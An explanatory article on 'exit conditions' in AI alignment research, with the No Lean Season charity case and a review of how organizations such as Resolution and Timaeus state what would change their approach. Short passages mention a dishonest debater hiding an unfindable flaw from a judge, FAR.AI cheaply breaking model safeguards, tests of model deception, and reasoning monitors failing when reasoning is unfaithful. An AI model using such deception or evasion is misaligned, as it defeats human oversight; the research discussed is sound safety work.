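# Exit conditions in AI alignment research, and how to check organizations against their published strategies

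## What an exit condition is

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them intend, including systems that may become more capable than those people. Universities, nonprofits, government programmes and AI companies all do this work. Nobody yet knows which methods will be enough, so organizations pursue different ones, some of which will fail.

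An exit condition is an advance statement of what evidence would lead an organization to drop or change its approach. A rough example is "If the method has not worked on a full-sized model by the end of next year, we will stop." Some alignment organizations have published exit conditions, and others have changed their approach without one.

An exit condition makes sense only in relation to the plan it would end. A research agenda is a set of problems and methods that an organization pursues together because it expects them to solve a larger problem. In interpretability, for example, researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from the numbers inside it. A theory of change is an organization's account of how it expects its work to lead to safer AI. An interpretability team might expect that its tools will reveal deception that ordinary testing misses, that developers will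 run those tools before releasing a model, and that they will hold back models that fail. Any of these steps can fail separately. The tools may not work on large models, or developers may ignore tools that do work. An exit condition states in advance what would count as failure at one of these steps.

### The five parts

A hypothetical laboratory builds probes, which are small programs that read a language model's internal activity and flag when the model is lying. The laboratory states on its website, "We will reconsider if progress is slow." Nobody could show that it had broken this promise, because its staff can define "progress", "slow" and "reconsider" however they need to at the time.

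An exit condition first needs a trigger, an observable event or measurement. "We will reconsider if our probes miss the lies we trained a test model to tell" gives outsiders something to observe, but it doesn't specify whether a probe that catches half of the lies has passed.

The laboratory could settle that by setting a threshold, such as catching 80 percent of the lies with false alarms on no more than 5 percent of honest answers. It needs both numbers, since a probe that flags every answer catches every lie.

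Without a date, the staff can always reply that the probes have not reached 80 percent yet, so suppose they choose 31 December 2027. They must also say who decides whether the condition has been met. The head of the probe team knows the work best but has the most to lose from a bad score, so the laboratory might ask outsiders to run the test and its board to act on the result.

The last part of an exit condition is the action that follows. "Reconsider" commits the laboratory to a meeting at most. If the laboratory names a real action instead, the sentence reads: "If our probes catch fewer than 80 percent of the lies we trained a test model to tell, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent or less, in a test that two outside researchers will run by 31 December 2027, our board will close the project by 31 March 2028 and move its staff to other work."

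The new version is clumsy and may be mistaken. The 80 percent figure is a guess, and a probe that scores 78 percent might be well worth keeping. Having all five parts makes a condition checkable, but doesn't ensure that it is wise.

### Milestones, pledges and safety thresholds

Several other kinds of public promise look like exit conditions. A milestone is a result that an organization expects by a certain date, such as a working probe by June. Missing it doesn't commit the organization to any action unless it has also said what it would do in that case. A pledge of resources, such as a promise to spend a fifth of the budget on probes, covers only what goes into the work, so an organization can keep it even if the research fails.

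A safety framework, an AI developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities of its models to safeguards or pauses, is closer to an exit condition. It can have all five parts: a test of what a model can do, a score that counts as dangerous, a schedule for testing, a responsible executive and a required response. But a framework is triggered by a fact about the model, such as that it can help an amateur build a weapon, whereas the probe laboratory's trigger is whether its own research works. A pledge to pause is still a promise to leave a course of action when certain evidence arrives, and outsiders can check it in much the same way.

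One version that funders use is the stage gate, a planned decision point at which further money or staff depends on the results so far. Global Innovation Fund's *Can RCTs inform scaling decisions* describes investing in development projects this way, starting with a small pilot, then a larger demonstration, then expansion. At the end of each stage, the funder either invests more or abandons the project. A stage gate specifies when the decision will be made and who will make it, but often not what results are good enough to continue. A time box is stricter, because the work stops after a fixed period unless it has shown a stated kind of result.

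### What can become of a condition

Once an organization has published a condition and its trigger has occurred, the organization can act on it or not. It can also change the wording beforehand. Two further outcomes cover cases in which there was never a usable condition to begin with. With the probe laboratory as the example:

- Honoured: the probes catch 62 percent of the lies, and the board closes the project by March.
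- Ignored: the probes catch 62 percent, and the project carries on as before.
- Rewritten: in October 2027, with scores stuck near 60 percent, the laboratory lowers its threshold to 50.
- Unannounced-condition pivot: a laboratory that never published a condition drops probes and takes up policy work.
- Untestable: the laboratory promises to stop "when probes no longer seem promising to us", and nobody outside can tell whether that day has come.

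These labels describe what an organization did and don't imply that it acted well or badly. A laboratory may lower a threshold because its score has become embarrassing, or because someone has found a fault in the test. An unannounced pivot may be an excellent decision. A condition whose date has not passed has no outcome yet.

### Escalation of commitment

The main argument for writing a condition down early is that people are poor judges of their own failing projects. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people keep investing in a course they chose even though its results keep getting worse. In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a company's financial officer. Some of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others learned that a different officer had already chosen. All of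 them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Staw measured commitment by the share of the new money that went to the division chosen the first time.

The students gave more money to a division if they had picked it themselves, and more if it had done badly. The two effects compounded, so they gave the most when a division they had picked did badly. The usual explanation is self-justification, since investing again lets people put off admitting that the first investment was a mistake.

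Later researchers have confirmed only part of this. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 365 people and found no escalation; participants put more money into whichever division looked more promising. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 400 people. Those who had made the first choice gave that division $11.49 million on average after good results and $8.41 million after bad ones. Those who had inherited the choice gave $9.02 million and $6.99 million. Both groups gave less after bad results, the reverse of what Staw had found, and the effects of bad results and of having made the choice did not compound. But after good and bad results alike, people who had made the choice gave more than those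 who had inherited it. The case for exit conditions can still rest on that narrower finding.

The wider literature supports the idea more strongly. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) used meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies, to compare the causes of escalation that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of over 160 studies with strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money and time. An alignment agenda that a team has worked on for years fits that description well.

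Some of this research bears on how to write an exit condition. Psychologists looking for remedies have found that it helps to set a minimum target in advance and plan to change policy if the project misses it. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organization rather than students, and found conditional support for having someone other than the original decision-maker do the later review.

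The evidence on defaults partly counts against time boxes. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, asked students to imagine running a radar project that had used half its budget when a competitor launched a better product. The students rated their willingness to continue at 57 out of 100 when the project would end unless they authorized more money, and at 40 when it would continue unless they stopped it. Across four experiments, the gap was modest (0.37 standard deviations) but in the same direction. People who have just had bad news apparently want to act, and under a time box the action is to renew. However, these were imagined decisions by individuals. In a real organization, a project can also continue because nobody gets round to ending it, and a time box still guards against that.

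### No Lean Season

Evidence Action is a charity that takes anti-poverty measures that have done well in experiments and tries to deliver them to millions of people. Its exit from one programme, No Lean Season, is among the better-documented anywhere, and shows how much can depend on a missing threshold. The programme lent farm labourers in northern Bangladesh about $20 to travel to a city for work during the months when there is no farm work and many families skip meals. In a 2014 trial, according to NPR's *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed* (2019), the offer raised the share who made the trip from 34 to 77 percent, and those who went earned enough to give their families another meal a day. A 2008 trial had also gone well, but a 2013 trial had failed, possibly because of political violence that year.

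In 2017 the charity offered loans to 158,155 households, up from 16,268 the year before, according to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*. A randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who receives the offer, ran alongside the expansion. Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2018) wrote in *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* that a main goal was to replicate the earlier findings.

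The organizations involved mostly talked beforehand about expanding the programme. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research nonprofit that worked on the trial, stated in *Improving Seasonal Income Security During the Lean Season in Bangladesh* that the programme would expand to millions of people if it proved effective at this scale. GiveWell researches charities and recommends a short list of them to donors. GiveWell (2017) wrote that February that the existing evidence might be enough to put the programme on the list before the trial had results, and it added the programme in November without waiting for them.

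Evidence Action came closest to setting an exit condition in May 2018, about two months before it began to discuss the preliminary results with GiveWell. Its *Turning Evidence into Action* (2018) set out four criteria for deciding whether a programme in its incubator should advance or leave: impact, cost-effectiveness, scalability and strategic fit. The scalability criterion was fairly definite, in that Evidence Action would drop any programme that it or its implementing partners could not deliver at scale, whatever the reason. None of the criteria included a number or a date.

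The trial found no evidence that the loans had changed migration, and no statistically significant effect on income or consumption. The researchers thought that loan officers might have lent to the wrong people, that floods might have spoiled the season, or that the idea might not work at this scale. They considered the first explanation most likely. The local partner found about 160,000 eligible people, when it had expected about 100,000, but did not raise its officers' lending targets to match. Mushfiq Mobarak, the economist who devised the programme, told NPR he suspected that officers had lent to the keenest applicants, who would have made the trip anyway, and stopped once they reached their targets.

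Evidence Action stopped raising money for No Lean Season in November 2018, changed the design and ran a second large trial. GiveWell halved its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness and, with the charity's agreement, took it off the list. Evidence Action also announced that it would seek no new funding unless it could confirm the source of the problem and fix it. This commitment was much closer to a full exit condition, because it had a trigger (the second trial), an expected date (mid-2019) and an action (seeking no new funding). It still had no threshold, and Evidence Action itself would decide whether the problem had been fixed.

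Evidence Action decided to close No Lean Season before the second trial had reported. In February 2019 it learned of allegations that its partner had sought to bribe officials over the programme's approval, and it ended the partnership. Outside investigators could not corroborate any bribe, though the partner gave them limited cooperation. Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* attributes the closure to both the 2017 results and the loss of the partner. Rebuilding could have taken one to two years, and the charity thought it could do more good elsewhere. It added that it was not calling migration subsidies ineffective, and that a January accident that killed five people from participating households had not driven the decision. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, from June 2019, relays the charity's view that losing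 the partner had "tipped the balance" and brought the decision forward.

The charity honoured its exit condition when it stopped fundraising, since that decision followed from the impact criterion and a trial set up to test it. It is harder to tell whether the closure did the same. The closure fits the scalability criterion of May 2018 if "cannot deliver" includes being able to deliver again, but at too high a price. Karen Levy of Evidence Action had put the policy to NPR more bluntly: "If we find that they're not having impact, then we'll shut it down." By that standard, the charity should have closed the programme in 2018 because of the 2017 result, and a sceptic could describe the second trial as escalation. The charity could reasonably reply that it had a specific explanation to test and had stopped asking donors for more. Because the criteria had no threshold, both closing in 2018 and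 running a second trial would have complied with them.

### Reasons for and against stating conditions

Publishing a condition helps an organization's credibility as well as its self-discipline, particularly where the people who pay for the work are not the people it serves. Levy observed that a charity with good fund-raisers can keep an ineffective programme going for years. Donors to alignment research are in a similar position, since few of them can judge the results themselves. Catherine Hollander of GiveWell said of Evidence Action's decision not to seek a place on the 2018 list, "It makes us trust them more." She was praising candour about a bad result rather than a condition written beforehand, but a written condition makes that candour harder to avoid. Staff also benefit, because researchers considering a project can see what would end it, and its ending need not look like a judgement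 on the team.

An organization can have reasonable grounds for not setting an exit condition. Research is unpredictable, and a theoretical agenda may show nothing for years before it produces a result. An alignment team may also get only one attempt at an unsolved problem, whereas a loan programme can run the same test every season on thousands of households. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Enabling Stage Based Learning* (2024), which presents a framework for staged testing, warns that the framework may suit advocacy and other attempts at systemic change less well. For alignment research of this kind, a condition about the next step in the argument is easier to write than one about final success.

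Thresholds also encourage gaming. If Mobarak is right, the loan officers in Bangladesh met their targets honestly but still defeated the programme's purpose. A team whose jobs depend on a score of 80 percent will be tempted to choose easier lies for its test model, which is a good reason to let someone else run the test.

Publishing an exit condition also has risks. A rival can quote a missed threshold without the explanation, and a nervous funder can withdraw at the first poor score, well before the condition's deadline. An organization that abandons its strategy may also lose trust, since in experiments observers have trusted people who stuck with a failing course more than people who abandoned it. An organization with these worries can write its conditions down and show them only to its board. This keeps most of the self-discipline but gives up the credibility, because outsiders can't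 distinguish it from an organization that has no conditions.

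## Which alignment organizations say what would change their approach

An exit condition is easiest to write before the work begins, when nobody has a result to defend. Resolution, a nonprofit, had that chance when it launched in June 2026 as Sequent, a name it changed two weeks later. Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that applied mathematics to alignment. Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 461*, described the plan as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets.

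### Resolution

In its launch post, *Alignment is not on track*, Resolution describes a set of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail", but does not say when it would drop one. Any success would give people better grounds, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, for expecting it to behave well. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff in two years. It sought $100–150 million at first and planned to seek at least ten times more if it could show that it was successfully exploring many lines of research.

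Resolution comes closest to saying what would change its approach when it discusses debate, a training method in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The hope is that honesty will be the winning strategy. Resolution says debate is useless if its safe outcome exists in theory but practical training cannot reach it. Researchers can test this by training small models to debate and seeing where they end up, so it is a usable trigger. But Resolution doesn't say how many failed attempts would be enough, or what its debate researchers would do afterwards.

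Debate has already run into one serious obstacle. In a June 2026 interview with the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI after he hired her. People debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know them. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules, then found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could present an argument so complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was, and then challenge the honest debater to point it out. Irving said there is still no good solution. He thinks the problem could affect any form of scalable oversight, meaning methods in which AI models help supervise models too capable for people to check unaided.

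Resolution has nevertheless made scalable oversight one of its first bets. This is defensible, because a new set of rules might avoid the problem. It also shows that a negative result doesn't by itself lead researchers to abandon an approach. They can reasonably keep working for years despite a known obstacle, and only an exit condition written beforehand would limit how long they continue.

Resolution has a plan in case its whole portfolio disappoints. Part of its purpose is to demonstrate obstacles that make alignment hard, and it stayed independent of the AI companies partly so that it could raise the alarm. Irving told 80,000 Hours that finding such obstacles would count as a success. This is a healthy attitude to research, but it makes failure harder to recognize. A proof that debate cannot work would be valuable, but a team could also spend two years without finding either a method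 or an obstacle, and that would be a failure.

In August 2026, Resolution was advertising for a chief operating officer to help decide how to divide money between bets and how to keep staff celebrating negative results, according to *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Resolution was then about two months old and had nearly 30 staff, so it may still write the rules that its launch post lacks.

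Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has also attached a condition to its support for Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution gets $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution intends to raise larger sums once it has demonstrated success with partly automated research, but it does not define success.

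### Timaeus before the merger

Timaeus, which merged with Resolution in 2026, had been more specific about what could prove it wrong. In July 2023, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* outlined Timaeus's agenda of understanding neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. The researchers expected this structure to appear in phase transitions, changes from one distinct state to another, as when water freezes. They drew on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that describes such changes in systems that learn.

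When Timaeus launched that October, with a $142,000 grant, it said the agenda was a good investment if many of the important structures form in phase transitions. Finding out whether they do was one of its top priorities. That is a clear trigger, but Timaeus didn't say how many would be enough or what it would do if the answer was no. In the comments on the announcement, Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who established the agenda, described one way it could fail. The big transitions might be easy to see without new theory, while the ones that matter for alignment might be too small to study without a great deal of computing power.

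Four months later, Timaeus reported that it had significantly reduced its two main uncertainties. The first was whether singular learning theory was useful for real networks. Timaeus and its collaborators could now accurately estimate the theory's central quantity, which measures how complex a network's solution is, in simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The second was whether structure forms in phase transitions. They had found previously hidden transitions in a language model with 3 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards. Because these transitions were not always fast, Timaeus began calling them "developmental stages". It no longer needed all structure to form this way, and it expected that enough did for the agenda to be viable.

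A sceptic could say that Timaeus widened its target after seeing the results. But the new name is consistent with what Murfet had already written in October 2023, that the theory's transitions are not the same as a sudden visible drop in a network's errors and that the link between the two was not obvious. If Timaeus had stated beforehand what share of structures would count as "many", outsiders could have judged for themselves.

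In the same update, Timaeus expected to have some idea by the middle of 2024 whether software could find and analyse the working parts of a network automatically, but it did not say what it would decide based on the answer. In February 2025 Timaeus wrote that it had extended its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, which removed its chief concerns about whether the work was tractable. It also told donors on Manifund, a site for funding projects, that it had gone straight to the last project in its proposal because the proposal had not raised all the money it asked for and progress elsewhere had opened up new possibilities. These are ordinary reasons to reorder research, and a condition about phase transitions would not have covered either of them.

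### Conditions ranked by strength

A condition with a number or a date binds an organization most, because outsiders can check it without asking anyone. In these documents, Timaeus comes closest with its expectation "by mid-year to have some idea" of what was feasible, which has a date but no number.

Some funding also depends on stage gates. The last $52 million of Coefficient Giving's funding for Resolution is "conditional on a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Both conditions concern inputs, so Resolution could hire excellent people, use all its compute and pass the gate without learning anything about alignment.

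A time box depends on somebody enforcing its end. Timaeus's 2023 announcement of "a research sprint to test the assumptions of this approach" is a weak example because Timaeus gave no length for the sprint and did not promise to stop if the assumptions were wrong.

Scenario plans describe what an organization would do in a bad future, but they usually don't specify how it would know that future had arrived. Resolution's plan is an example: "if we find only obstacles, it is easier to be loud from the outside."

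The weakest kind of statement expresses general openness to changing course. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a nonprofit whose founders, some of them cryptographers, want to design AI systems with safety properties they can analyse in advance. It writes that "an impossibility result may show that a problem must be reformulated". This is better than most statements of openness because a proof either holds or doesn't, so RESI doesn't have to set a threshold. But almost any theorist could agree with the statement and continue the same work.

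The table compares these statements with the five parts of an exit condition. "None found" refers only to the document in that row, and the organization may have published the missing part elsewhere.

| Document | Trigger | Threshold | Date | Who decides | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, launch post, October 2023 | Whether many important structures form in phase transitions | None found | None found | None found | None found |
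| Timaeus, progress update, February 2024 | Whether automatic analysis of networks looks feasible | None found | Mid-2024 | None found | None found |
| Resolution, launch post, June 2026 | Finding only obstacles to alignment | None found | None found | None found | Raise the alarm in public |
| Resolution, grant announcement, summer 2026 | Hiring success and need for computing power | None found | None found | None found | Release of a further $52 million |
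| RESI, website, 2026 | A proof that a goal is impossible | The proof itself | None found | None found | Reformulate the problem |

The table lists a trigger in every row but doesn't identify who would decide whether it had occurred. The actions are also mild, and none of them would close a line of research.

Five other organizations with longer histories have their own sections below: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Redwood Research, Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center and ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research.

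### Portfolios and single agendas

Resolution might answer that a portfolio needs exit conditions less than a single agenda does. A portfolio can survive several failed bets, and Irving does not expect to need every bet to succeed, so nobody has to defend a failing one as if the whole organization depended on it.

The bets may also complement one another. Resolution's founders think singular learning theory could show when to intervene in a model's training but not what behaviour to aim for, and that scalable oversight might fill that gap. A bet that looks poor on its own could prove valuable in combination with another, so a fixed threshold for each could end work that should continue.

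This argument can be used to protect any bet indefinitely, because the head of a struggling team can always say that another team's result may rescue it. Resolution gives its research directors substantial autonomy over direction, culture and hiring, so the people best placed to judge a bet will often be the ones who chose it. The 2025 replication of Staw's experiment suggests that they will tend to judge it generously. An organization with a portfolio can also show funders its best bet, while a single-agenda organization with no results will eventually have to explain that to them.

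Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within about two to three years. If he is right, an organization that continues a bet one year too long will have used a third to a half of the time available.

Portfolios therefore need conditions at least as much as single agendas do, but the consequences can be milder, because ending one bet can mean moving a few people and some computing power to other teams, while ending a single agenda may mean closing an organization. Resolution could say, for example, that if its debate researchers have not found rules that defeat the unfindable-flaw strategy in a simple mathematical model by the end of 2027, half their computing budget will go to other teams. Such a condition is easy to honour and to reverse if it proves mistaken.

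An organization with a portfolio also already has people who can make the decision. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, a 2026 post by researchers who study the mathematics of goals and decision-making, warns that the team expects to disagree at times with the research priorities of other parts of the organization. Colleagues who disagree with a bet know enough to judge it and didn't choose it. But they also compete for the same money, so Resolution would probably want someone from outside to take part too.

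So far, Resolution has explained more about how it adds bets to its portfolio than about how it drops them. The final list will depend on which research directors join, and Irving has invited researchers to pitch new areas.

### The Alignment Project, FAR.AI and the evaluators

Several of Resolution's founders had already changed their approach once, when they moved there from AISI. Their team at AISI ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme to fund alignment research. *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile published by the research training programme MATS, states that Holness-Tofts led the project's strategy and operations before he co-founded Resolution. Irving described the team's work at AISI as a bet on field building, which means bringing more researchers into alignment, and Resolution as a pivot towards machines.

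Irving did not say that field building had failed, and he gave family reasons for his own departure from AISI. Resolution's case for automation is that coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, so researchers can automate many experiments, and that AI models have begun to settle open problems in mathematics. The founders moved towards something that had become possible, so a condition that covers only failure would not have applied. An organization could plan for such a change by stating what AI models would have to do before it shifted money from grants to computing. The Alignment Project belongs to AISI, and the departure of the people who ran it doesn't show that the institute has changed its strategy.

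FAR.AI is a nonprofit that runs AI safety conferences and does research, including attacking the safeguards of AI models to find their weaknesses. Its *News* page records what it has done rather than its strategy, but it suggests a condition under which FAR.AI could change its approach. In 2024 its researchers investigated whether making models larger would be enough to make them robust, meaning reliable under attack and in unusual situations. A clear yes would have removed much of the reason for their work.

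Two years later they were still finding weaknesses. In July 2026 they tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and broke two of them, each for less than $300. FAR.AI could turn a test like this into an exit condition by naming the amount that breaking any leading model's safeguards would have to cost before it moved staff to other problems. The page also records a project that left because it had matured. The Safe AI Forum, which organizes international meetings of scientists, began under FAR.AI's sponsorship and became an independent nonprofit in 2025.

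Apollo Research and METR mainly evaluate AI models. Apollo is best known for testing whether models deceive people, and METR for measuring the length of tasks models can complete. Their work makes AI safer only if somebody acts on the results. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI often took research by such groups to other governments along with its own, and that those governments listened more than they would have to METR or Apollo alone.

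An evaluator's theory of change can therefore fail even if all its tests are accurate. A good exit condition for an evaluator would cover whether anyone uses its results, as well as their quality. For example, the evaluator might commit to retiring a test if no developer or government has acted on its results in two years.

### Companies with no agenda to check

Most alignment work at AI companies is harder to check, because some companies have not published a plan for it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists what each large developer had made public by the end of that year.

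| Company | Public alignment agenda listed | Safety framework listed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "None", apart from one researcher's personal views | Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Anthropic | Several documents, including research directions and a checklist | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| xAI | No entry | Risk Management Framework |
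| Meta | No entry | Frontier AI Framework |

The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so the missing entries for xAI and Meta are weak evidence. "None" for OpenAI is stronger evidence, because the reviewers considered the question. The personal views are from Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, and don't commit the company to anything.

All five companies had a safety framework, so outsiders could look up what each had promised to do about dangerous models. But the review lists no research agenda for OpenAI, xAI or Meta, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether those companies' alignment research was going to plan. Arb Research also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers choose for themselves. If he meant this literally, it is unclear who at OpenAI could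 promise to end a line of research.

The most common approach in the industry is iterative alignment, Arb Research's term for repeatedly adjusting a model until its outputs improve. Arb estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on it. In its review, Arb summarizes the reasoning behind the approach as a set of assumptions, including that a model will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt and that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Evidence against any of these assumptions could serve as a trigger for changing the approach, but the people relying on them work for competing companies, and no single company is responsible for the approach or has to defend every assumption.

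An outsider can still draw up possible triggers from the review, because most of its research agenda entries include a theory of change. According to the entry on monitoring a model's written reasoning, for example, the method works only while that reasoning accurately reflects how the model reaches its answers. A company that relies on this monitoring could say how much accuracy it needs and what it would do if accuracy fell below that level.

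Some agendas would need a better test before they could use an exit condition. Unlearning means trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. According to one critique that Arb Research lists, existing evaluations of unlearning are inconclusive. If that is right, a team could set a precise threshold today and still not know whether it had met it.

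## How outsiders can compare conduct with strategy

Few alignment organizations have published an exit condition that anyone could check. An outsider who wants to know whether an organization is following its strategy therefore has to rely on the public record of what it has done: publications, job posts, staff lists, accounts, grants and announcements.

The checker first settles on a dated version of the strategy and works out what the organization would do if it followed that version. The checker then collects the records, allows for the delay in each one, and asks the organization for its explanation before judging whether its conduct matched the strategy. This order matters because people who start with the records can usually find some reading of the strategy that fits the records.

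### The dated text

Organizations often revise a web page without changing its address, so an outsider needs a copy from the period being checked. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps old versions of many pages, and some libraries have similar collections.

Even a routine web page can change in ways that matter. According to a January 2009 copy of the US Internal Revenue Service's *Annual Exempt Organization Return* page, a charity could automatically take three extra months to file its yearly return and could apply for three more. On the current version, the automatic extension is six months. Anyone who used the current page to decide whether a charity needed permission in 2009 to file late would apply the wrong rule.

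An archived copy shows only that certain words were online on a certain day. If the March copy of a strategy contains a threshold and the September copy doesn't, the organization removed it sometime in those six months, but the copies don't show whether that was before or after a bad result. Anyone who expects to check a strategy again should save their own copies at regular intervals.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a promise applies. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary AI commitments drawn up by the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July 2023 version covered models more powerful than any already released, while the September 2023 version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Under the July wording, a company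 that trailed its rivals could release its strongest model yet without the commitments covering it.

### What the strategy predicts

Suppose the probe laboratory from the first section wrote in January 2025 that it would spend most of the next two years on probes that detect lies. If it followed that plan, it should have advertised for people who can train probes, published some papers about probes by late 2026, and spent more on this work than on anything else.

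Outsiders need to compare each prediction with what they would expect to see if the laboratory had changed its strategy. "The laboratory will publish papers on AI safety" is useless, because it would be just as true if the staff had abandoned probes for policy work. A paper on a new kind of probe is much better evidence that they are still following the strategy. It also helps to write down beforehand what a switch to policy would look like, such as job posts in Washington.

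The White House commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each tied to a verbatim excerpt. One commitment became four questions, including whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To answer it, they looked for a named team and for documents showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met this test.

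More companies might have passed a different, equally reasonable test. Wang and colleagues also refined their tests while scoring, as disagreements came up, so they already knew some of the evidence when they finalized them. That is hard to avoid with a promise as vague as "protecting children". They published every score with its justification so that others could disagree.

### Papers, job posts and staff lists

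Publications show which topics an organization worked on, but they appear late. The probe laboratory could close its project in March and still publish probe papers in December, because its staff were writing up old results. Publications also contain only what the organization chose to release, and researchers are less keen to write up failed experiments. Joint papers are hard to credit to a single organization. Larks, a donor who reviewed the field every year from 2016 to 2021, listed each paper under its first author's organization, which is simple but can hide most of what a collaborative team does.

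Job posts are quicker and show what an organization intends to do, as Resolution's advertisement for a chief operating officer did. But the organization may never fill the position, or may be replacing someone who left. If a post disappears, the organization may have hired somebody, run out of money or changed its mind.

Staff lists show who actually joined. They are more useful for spotting departures, which organizations rarely announce, but the checker has to compare archived copies. Larks asked organizations each year whether anyone significant had joined or left, and found them far more willing to talk about arrivals. Departures are easy to overinterpret. If the head of the probe team leaves, the laboratory may be dropping probes, or the person may just want to live nearer their parents.

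### Form 990

An organization's accounts show where its money went, so they are harder to embellish than a strategy page. Most tax-exempt organizations in the United States must file a yearly return, and the main version is Form 990. Anna Helfen, a tax manager at the accounting firm Aprio, says the public can find these forms through the IRS, the charity databases GuideStar and Charity Navigator, and often the organization's own website.

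Part III is the most useful part for checking a strategy. There, an organization describes what it accomplished in its three largest programmes by expenses. It also gives each programme's expenses, grants and revenue, according to *How to Report Program Service Accomplishments on Your 990 Form*, a guide from Tax990, which sells filing software. If the probe laboratory spent $3 million on probes one year and $1 million the next, while a new policy programme grew to $2 million, the laboratory would need to explain how that change fits its published strategy.

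Tax990's *Form 990 Filing Instructions for 2025* also lists Part VII for the pay of an organization's members, Part IX for its expenses by function and Part X for its balance sheet. Outsiders can use Part VII to check whether a departing research director stayed on the payroll, and Part X to check whether a laboratory that blamed a change of plan on lack of money was short of it.

Part III can mislead because the organization writes the descriptions itself. Instrumentl (2026), which sells grant-search software, warns customers that many nonprofits use generic language there. If the probe laboratory reports a single programme called "AI safety research", its spending on probes could fall to zero without any visible change on the form. Organizations also have some discretion in how they split shared costs, such as rent, between programmes. A project that operates under another charity's sponsorship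 normally appears only in its sponsor's accounts, and AI companies and British government agencies don't file the form.

The accounts also arrive late. An organization must file by the 15th day of the fifth month after its accounting year ends, but can get six more months if it asks by that date, according to the IRS's *Topics for tax-exempt organizations ahead of May 15* (2026). For calendar year 2025, the ordinary deadline was 15 May 2026, and the extended one is 16 November because the 15th is a Sunday. Tax990's *Understanding Form 990-PF* gives the same dates for private foundations, which file a different version of the form.

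An organization can therefore spend money in January 2025 and not report it until more than 22 months later. A charity whose 2025 return is still not public in October 2026 may have done nothing wrong.

### Grants and announced pivots

Grant databases give the purpose of an award as the funder or recipient described it at the start. That is good evidence of a plan, but weaker evidence of what followed. For example, a database entry for Timaeus's original grant would not have shown that Timaeus later skipped to the last project in its proposal. If a grant is for general support, readers can't use its stated purpose to predict what specific work will follow.

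Databases can also be out of date. In December 2021 Larks found that the running total of payouts on the website of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to AI safety researchers, was about eight months, 55 grants and $3.5 million behind. Anyone relying on it would have missed most of what the fund supported that year. For funders that file Form 990, outsiders can compare the database with Schedule I, the attachment for grants within the United States, but it has the same long delay as the rest of the form.

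The announcement of a pivot is the only record that directly gives reasons, but it is also the one an organization has the most incentive to polish, and staff usually write it after making the decision. A checker can look for the same reasons in something the organization wrote earlier or in someone else's account. For example, GiveWell explained more clearly than Evidence Action how much the loss of the partner had mattered in the closure of No Lean Season.

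### Delay and the organization's explanation

Because the records are published after different delays, they can contradict each other even when everyone is honest. If the probe laboratory moved to policy in spring 2025, its job posts might change within weeks, but its probe papers could keep appearing into 2026, and its accounts for 2025 might not appear until November 2026. A checker who sorts these records by publication date will think the laboratory hired for policy and then went back to probes. Sorting them by when the work took place removes the contradiction.

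The checker should then ask the organization about whatever still doesn't fit its strategy, because public records often omit a simple explanation. Larks once scanned the publications of students who had won an AI fellowship run by Coefficient Giving in 2018 and 2019. He concluded that more than half had published nothing relevant to AI safety in the three years to 2021, and that only two had worked on anything he considered highly relevant.

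That looked like a failure, but Coefficient Giving explained that it had not meant the fellowship to be only about AI safety, and that part of the purpose was to build a community. Larks tested this claim too. If the fellowship had built a community, the winners should have been working together, but he found little evidence that they were. He still didn't understand what the fellowship was for.

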